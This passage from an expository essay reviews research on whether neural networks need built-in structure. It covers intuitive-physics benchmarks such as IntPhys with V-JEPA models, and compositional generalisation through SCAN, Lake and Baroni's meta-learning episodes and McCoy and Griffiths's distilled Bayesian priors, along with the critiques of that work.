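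| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-Predict1-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The main-set scores for models are the best of about a dozen runs with different settings, so they overstate the models' performance. On the held-out set, V-JEPA 2 passed 97 of 172 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time. People also had the harder task of judging each video separately. Some scores for single principles are higher, such as 75% for V-JEPA 2 on continuity with a moving camera, but these subsets are small.

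Bordes and colleagues suspect that memory is part of the problem, since V-JEPA processes only a few seconds of video at a time. Camera movement can't be the whole explanation, because the models also performed close to chance with a fixed camera.

Newer systems have trouble with a different test. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 video generators pairs of nearly identical pictures that should lead to different endings. For example, a box that sticks out slightly over a table's edge stays put, but one that sticks out a few millimetres further falls. Guessing would get both endings right 25% of the time, while the best generator, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, did so 18.3% of the time. Scores can fall below chance because a generator that gives both pictures the same ending scores zero, and unclear videos count as wrong. When the prompt revealed the correct ending, the best score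 rose to 73.7%, so most of the failures were not due to an inability to draw the correct ending.

A language model that answered from the same kind of picture did better. It changed its answer on 61% of steps that crossed the tipping point and on only 15% of equally large steps that didn't. The poor 2025 results for language models may therefore be out of date, at least for this type of question.

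### Can a network pass without remembering the object?

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested more directly whether V-JEPA 2 keeps track of an object after it is hidden. They hid a moving ball and compared the predictor's vectors for the hidden region with the encoder's vectors for the same scene with and without the ball. In 92% of scenes, one model's prediction was closer to the version with the ball immediately after it disappeared. About a quarter of a second later, this was true in none of the scenes, although a weak trace of the ball remained. The same model had scored 84.2% on IntPhys.

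The information was available to the predictor, but the predictor made little use of it. When a box closed over the ball, a linear probe could still read the box's contents from the encoder's vectors for the remaining 3.5 seconds of the clip. The result also depends on how much of the picture is visible. When Xie and Alanwar hid about as much of the picture as in V-JEPA 2's original training, V-JEPA 2 kept track of the ball for 1.1 seconds, though two other models still lost track of it almost at once.

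After another 3,000 training steps on simple animations of balls in boxes, the predictor always predicted that the ball was still in the box, and its IntPhys score rose to 93.3%. But training on animations in which nothing moved raised the score to 93.8%. A high IntPhys score is therefore not good evidence that a network expects hidden objects to persist, which weakens the 2025 result on permanence.

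Averaging the error over the whole picture can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, measured the error only where and when the impossible event became visible. One partly trained V-JEPA passed 66 of 150 pairs by the usual measure, but in 19 of those 66, its error at the event was lower for the impossible video than for the possible one. That model did no better than chance overall, so the share may well be smaller in a model that performs well.

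### What the designers supplied

V-JEPA has a built-in representation of space and time but not of objects. Each patch covers a small, connected region of the picture for a short time, and the attention step receives the patch's height, width and time coordinates in a form that makes relative positions easy to use. Spatiotemporal contiguity, one of Marcus's ten candidates, is therefore part of the architecture. It isn't enough by itself, since the untrained networks with the same architecture scored close to chance.

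The masks are part of the training objective. Hiding the same block in every frame prevents the network from copying the missing part from the previous frame. This matters little for IntPhys, where hiding patches at random instead lowered scores by only about 5 points, compared with about 20 on ordinary video classification.

Xie and Alanwar propose that hiding a block in every frame also does little to train the predictor to remember what was there earlier, because it can often fill in the block from what surrounds it at the same instant. They didn't isolate this as the cause. Further training with the same type of mask on other videos enabled a smaller model to keep track of moving objects for over a second, so the masks can't be the only reason for the failure.

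If Garrido and colleagues are right, the choice of target is the most important thing the designers supplied. That choice is a general preference for what is predictable and contains no facts about objects, so it is much closer to Sutton's "meta-methods" than to core knowledge.

### From networks to infants

Garrido and colleagues conclude that an understanding of intuitive physics "does not require hardwired *core knowledge*". This is a fair reading of their results for networks and simple scenes, although the later work suggests that the networks understand less than it first seemed. Infants may still have core knowledge. As with grammar, showing that something can be learned refutes only the argument that it must be innate because it can't be learned.

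Spelke's argument relies more on how early infants succeed, but Spelke (1998) wrote that studies of infants had not yet ruled out any position between the view that encounters with objects wholly shape how infants represent them and the view that these representations are wholly independent of such encounters. The amount of experience that learning requires therefore matters, and networks could provide evidence about it.

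An infant who is awake for ten hours a day has about 1,500 hours of experience by five months. This is more than ten times the 128 hours of unique video that V-JEPA needed, so success at five months is not by itself a sign of innate knowledge. But counting repeats, the network processed about 175 times as many hours of video as the infant has been awake. The adults who filmed its videos also pointed the camera at whatever mattered.

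Two studies used recordings from cameras on children's heads instead. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of such video in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, and it scored 50% on IntPhys 2. This is weak evidence about the children's video in particular, because V-JEPA 2 scored only 52% in the same study. Xu and Cai's version is more informative because they also used easier tests. It trained on about 1,500 hours of video, counting repeats, which happens to match the estimate for a five-month-old. It stayed near 50% on one benchmark and reached only the mid-50s on the original IntPhys.

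If V-JEPA were a good model of an infant's general learning ability, this would favour Spelke, but there are several reasons to doubt that it is. The recordings begin at six months, when infants already pass the test with the screen, so neither network received the experience that matters most. Infants also handle objects and move around, which Su and colleagues think may be essential. According to *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026), Jean Piaget had already proposed that object permanence develops gradually through action. A better learner might also need less video. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) argues that some networks do learn efficiently by a child's standards.

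V-JEPA 2's failure to keep track of the hidden ball is also a problem for nativists. If a network can pass a violation-of-expectation test without keeping track of the hidden object, perhaps an infant can too. Psychologists have long worried that infants look longer for simpler reasons, such as a preference for certain sights, and they show infants a familiar event first partly to guard against this. But nobody can compare an infant's prediction for a hidden region with two versions of the scene, as Xie and Alanwar did with the network's prediction.

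Animals offer a more direct test of innateness, because researchers can control what a newborn sees. Garrido and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Justin Wood which found, according to its title, that newborn chicks form stable representations of objects "at the onset of visual object experience". A network trained on exactly what such a chick had seen, and no more often than the chick saw it, would be a much fairer test of the core knowledge hypothesis than one trained on 30 years of tutorial videos.

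## Structure that enters through the training data

Some researchers have written training data specifically to give a network structure that its architecture lacks. Anyone who inspected only the architecture would wrongly conclude that nobody had built any structure in. The people who filmed V-JEPA's tutorial videos, by contrast, were not trying to teach a network about objects.

### "Jump" without "jump twice"

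Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned the argument from systematicity into a test called SCAN, introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). A network has to translate commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In the best-known version, the training commands use other verbs in many combinations, but "jump" appears only by itself, paired with JUMP. The network then has to translate commands such as "jump twice".

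According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the recurrent networks of the time were almost perfect when the researchers divided the commands at random between training and test, but did very poorly when the test required longer action sequences or new uses of a word they had learned in isolation. Lake and Baroni contrasted this with a person who learns a new adjective, "daxy", and can immediately use it in any number of sentences.

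In a follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Lake, Baroni and Loula tested new combinations of familiar words, such as "jump around right". The networks generalised considerably better, but the researchers still concluded that the networks had not learned the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that the SCAN test does not necessarily measure strong generalisation.

The networks' mistake is also understandable. A learner that treats "jump" as a command that always stands alone fits every training example, just as Marcus's copying network fitted every even number. The data don't establish whether "jump" can combine with other words, and people have a bias toward assuming that it can.

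### A new grammar in every episode

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, supplied such a bias through the training data. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. A program generated a small grammar for each of 100,000 training episodes. In each episode, an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million weights received 14 study examples, but not the grammar itself, and had to carry out new instructions.

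This is a shortened version of the episode they kept for the test:

| Instruction | Output |
|---|---|
| dax | RED |
| wif | GREEN |
| lug | BLUE |
| dax fep | RED RED RED |
| wif blicket dax | GREEN RED GREEN |
| dax kiki lug | BLUE RED |

Suppose the next instruction is "wif blicket dax kiki lug". "Blicket" puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it, so "wif blicket dax" gives GREEN RED GREEN. "Kiki", which further examples show applies last, swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so the answer is BLUE GREEN RED GREEN. In another episode, "dax" might be the word that swaps and "kiki" might mean GREEN. Memorising the words' meanings therefore doesn't help, and the network has to learn how to work them out and combine them.

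Lake and Baroni gave the same task to 25 people, who answered 80.7% of the instructions correctly. The most systematic of ten trained networks got everything right when it gave its most probable answer. When the researchers instead sampled answers from the network's probabilities, it scored 82.4%. On outputs longer than any in the study examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%.

The network's overall accuracy is close to people's partly because of its training data. Lake and Baroni replaced 20% of the correct answers with the kinds of mistakes people make, choosing that share to match human accuracy. A symbolic model with similar mistakes added predicted people's answers about as well as the network did. The network clearly beat that model on a second task, in which people guessed the meanings of words without any examples, but the network had trained on other participants' guesses.

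The perfect score is better evidence that practice with episodes works. The same architecture, trained in the usual way on just the 14 study examples, got no instruction right in any of ten runs. Training it first on all the practice material, but without the study examples that show what the words mean in each episode, did not raise its accuracy, so the network needed practice at inferring a grammar and not only more sentences.

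Lake and Baroni then returned to SCAN, and to COGS, the benchmark behind Kim and Linzen's result with "hedgehog". Instead of inventing grammars, they mostly shuffled the meanings of words between episodes. These are the error rates in percent:

| Test | Usual training | Training with episodes |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, random division | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| SCAN, new commands with "jump" | 99.27 | 0.22 |
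| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13 | 0.04 |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100.00 | 0.06 |
| COGS, new uses of words | 6.08 | 0.87 |

The shuffling changes the test, however. If "jump" takes the place of "walk" in an episode, the network is trained on "jump twice", usually with "jump" meaning some other action. The training data therefore no longer contain the gap that made SCAN difficult. The network still has to infer from one study example that "jump" now means JUMP, but it has already learned that "twice" can follow "jump".

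Even with this practice, the network had error rates of 100% on SCAN commands that required longer action sequences and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS. Lake and Baroni explain that the network can handle a new episode only if it resembles the practice episodes. The network also cannot produce an output symbol it has never used, which is Marcus's old objection. They don't think children practise thousands of invented grammars, though children might get better at combining words through other kinds of practice and incentives.

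### A prior written as a program

Lake and Baroni's network learns each new grammar without changing its weights. McCoy and Griffiths used meta-learning to find good initial weights for further training, in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025).

They wanted to give a network the advantages of a Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior, a probability for every hypothesis before it sees any data. It then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule,

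$$P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

where $h$ is a hypothesis and $d$ the data. Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi had built such a learner for formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. After seeing "a", "aa" and "aaa", it infers that any number of a's is allowed, because that rule is shorter than a list of three strings. But it needs between a minute and seven days to learn one language, and it could not realistically learn English.

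McCoy and Griffiths first wrote a program that assembles languages from a few operations, such as joining two strings, choosing between them, or repeating one. One of the operations can also nest a pattern inside itself, which gives AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on. Simple languages get a higher probability. The program then generated 25,000 languages, and an LSTM learned from them one at a time. For each language, a temporary copy of the network trained on some strings and took a test on others. The learning rule then changed the original weights $\theta$ so that the next copy would do better after training:

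$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}\big(\theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta)\big)$$

The expression in the large brackets is the copy after one training step, though in practice the copy took several. $\beta$ and $\eta$ are step sizes. Unlike in ordinary training, the objective rewards weights that are good to start from, even if they predict badly at first.

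On 56 new formal languages, the resulting network learned from nearly as few examples as the Bayesian learner and took at most two and a half minutes. The same architecture with random initial weights needed about ten times as many examples.

The benefit for English was much smaller. After training on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to their children, the prepared network had a perplexity of 19.67, compared with 19.75 for the ordinary one. The difference grew when McCoy and Griffiths used less text. With a small network and one thirty-second of the words, the perplexities were 51.2 and 57.4, respectively. The prepared network also performed better on repeated structures like "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen", which resemble those in its earlier training. On other sentences in the researchers' own grammar tests, it had little or no advantage.

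These results fit Manning's expectations of built-in structure, but they don't show that a network can learn English as quickly as a child. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a comment on the 2025 paper, also argues that the paper's simulations don't support that conclusion.

### Did the network learn the prior?

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, tested whether networks had acquired the preference for simplicity built into the program. They built 5,000 formal languages and trained some networks mostly on simple ones and others mostly on more complex ones. If the networks had acquired the preference, those trained mostly on complex languages should have generalised worse, but there was no clear difference.

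Goodale and colleagues also tried practice with a single language. Strings like "abc", "aabbcc" and "aaabbbccc" helped as much with other languages as the full set of 5,000 languages did. If the network had absorbed a prior concentrated on one language, it should have done terribly on any other. They think the network instead learns mechanisms it can reuse, such as counters. The GRU, a similar recurrent design that can't learn to count, gained nothing from practice, as this explanation predicts. The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers did not look for counters inside the networks.

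*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects even to calling the network's initial weights a "prior". A Bayesian prior keeps influencing a learner however long it studies the data, whereas initial weights set only where training starts. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the data for each formal language. When Well and colleagues trained for longer, the network fitted the training strings better and new strings worse, to some degree in all 56 languages.

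The original evaluation also considered only the 25 most frequent strings in a language. To test longer ones, Well and colleagues used the language whose strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 a's, the network got the ending right for up to 38 a's and failed on all longer strings. Training on 100,000 strings raised the limit only to 45. The Bayesian learner had found the rule, which applies to any number of a's.

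The network did more than memorise, since 38 is over twice the longest length it had trained on. Its failures are also irrelevant to ordinary performance. In this language, each string continues to grow with probability 2/3, so the share with more than 38 a's is

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{38} \approx 2 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about one in five million. But critics who ask for rules with variables care about exactly these cases.

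McCoy and Griffiths succeeded by the broader definition of an inductive bias, because the initial weights make the network prefer some generalisations. Training on the researchers' languages happened to produce this bias, and Well and colleagues are right that it is not the prior the researchers wrote. Long training on a new language can gradually remove the bias.

### Learned or built in?

The prepared network learned its bias from examples, but the researchers wrote the program that generated them. Whether the bias counts as learned or built in depends on which round of learning is meant. It enters through the training data during practice with formal languages, but it is already in the initial weights when the network starts on English, so it is present before learning in the sense the innateness claim requires. McCoy and Griffiths don't claim that people acquire their biases by meta-learning,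 and comparing the practice to evolution would raise the same problems as comparing pretraining to evolution.

The engineering version of the claim depends more on what the designers had to know. Nobody built a counter into the LSTM. If Goodale and colleagues are right, it learned to count because the researchers trained it on problems that reward counting. Lake and Baroni likewise specified what it means to combine words correctly but not how a transformer should do it. Both experiments are therefore evidence against the view that a designer has to build symbolic operations into the architecture.

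Lake and Baroni's and McCoy and Griffiths's results don't show that general methods can do without a designer's knowledge of the domain. The program that generates Lake and Baroni's training data has variables, functions and rules for applying them, which are most of what a critic would want to build into the network. The ideas about the domain behind McCoy and Griffiths's data fit into a 21-kilobyte file. Sutton could object that such data contain a researcher's ideas about the domain just as a hand-written parser does.

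Systematic training data don't guarantee that a network will generalise systematically. The original SCAN commands followed perfectly regular rules, but the networks trained on them failed to generalise this way. Lake and Baroni's episodes worked because they made generalisation part of the objective. The network could lower its loss only by using words in ways the study examples had not shown.

### Symbols for the problem, networks for the process

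In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Griffiths, Lake, McCoy, Pavlick and Webb use these experiments in a more general argument about the mind. Several of them are interpreting their own results.

Their first premise is that psychologists and philosophers inferred that people think with symbols because people can combine familiar parts, produce endlessly many new thoughts and sentences, and learn from few examples.

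The second premise is that networks now show comparable abilities when researchers hold them to the same standards as people. Griffiths and colleagues cite the networks trained on episodes, those trained on sampled languages, and language models. For example, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that networks still fall short, especially in how much data they need, but point out that people are imperfect too.

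If both premises are true, these abilities alone no longer show that the mind works by manipulating symbols. Griffiths and colleagues don't conclude that symbols are irrelevant, because their third premise is that networks show these abilities only after training on data from symbolic systems. They count natural language, computer code, mathematics and formal languages as symbolic systems.

One way to reconcile the premises is to use a distinction made by the vision scientist David Marr. A computational-level account describes the problem a system solves and what the right solution would be. An algorithmic-level account describes the process and representations the system uses. The rules of addition, for example, define what a calculator has to work out, but not whether it carries digits or looks up answers in a table. On this view, symbols describe the problem that people and networks both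 solve, and neural networks may describe the process by which people solve it.

A defender of symbols can ask how the structure got into the data, since the first speakers had no text to learn from. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes earlier Bayesian models in which each generation learns a language from the previous one. After enough generations, which languages are likely depends only on the learners' prior and not on the original language. If human languages developed in this way, their systematic structure reflects biases that people had before learning them. A language model could then learn with weaker biases only because its training text already contains the structure that human biases produced.

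This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a language model's success as proof that people need no special biases, but less of one for Griffiths and colleagues, who don't claim this. The biases that shaped language also need not be symbolic or specific to language. Defenders of symbols can still reply that the role and filler codes in GPT-OSS resemble symbols at the level of process. Griffiths and colleagues accept that networks may turn out to implement symbol systems, so their conclusion is partly a prediction about what researchers will find inside them.

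An eliminativist would reject the third premise. Code and formal languages are symbolic by definition, but the two sides disagree about whether English is. If the linguist's grammar only approximates how people speak, then a language model learns from the output of brains, and its data need not have a symbolic source. The "only" claim is also hard to test, because almost every network that can hold a conversation has trained on a lot of text and code.

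I find no decisive answer to this in the human results.

Lake and Baroni's participants usually gave the answer the grammar required, as a symbolic account predicts, but about a fifth of their answers did not follow the grammar, often in regular ways.

### Is ordinary text a set of episodes?

Ordinary text may give a network similar practice without anyone intending it. For example, a surname recurs throughout a novel, and mathematical papers and programs define symbols and functions that they use later. The definition serves as a study example and each later use as a query. Names and definitions change from one document to the next, much as the meaning of "dax" changes between episodes.

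The mathematics is also similar. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* explains that a network trained to predict sequences from many different tasks comes to approximate a Bayesian learner for those tasks. *Everything Is Prediction* applies this to language models by treating text as a mixture of hidden tasks or topics $z$. The ideal prediction for the next word is then

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \int p(x_{t+1} \mid z)\, p(z \mid x_{1:t})\, dz$$

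where $x_{1:t}$ is the text so far. Suppose a list begins "hot cold, big small, wet", and there are only two possible tasks. If the list pairs opposites with probability 0.9, "dry" follows with probability 0.8 under that task and 0.1 under the other, so the prediction for "dry" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. Real language models only partly behave in this way. The order of the examples affects their predictions, for instance, even where it should make no difference.

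Designed episodes differ from ordinary text mainly because they reward little besides combining new items. Lake and Baroni changed the word meanings in every episode, so memorizing them didn't help. In ordinary text, "dog" nearly always means the same thing, and a model can predict a great deal from facts and common phrases. Ordinary text only occasionally requires combining new items, which may be one reason a model needs so much of it. This is a difference of degree, and a large enough collection of text could make up for it.

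McCoy and Griffiths chose their operations to give a network a particular bias, whereas novelists don't write for that purpose. Structure that a model learns from novels is therefore better evidence against the engineering version of the innateness claim than structure it learns from invented grammars. It is no better as evidence about how people came to have language, since people wrote the novels.

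Code and mathematics are in between. People designed their notations for their own use and made them systematic, with explicit definitions and rules that hold for any value of a variable. Developers decide how much of this material to include in the training data. Griffiths and colleagues note that developers also use symbolic verifiers, programs that check a model's reasoning, in later training. This training is much closer to Lake and Baroni's episodes than to reading novels, because in both cases someone specifies what a correct answer is and leaves the network to find a way to produce it.
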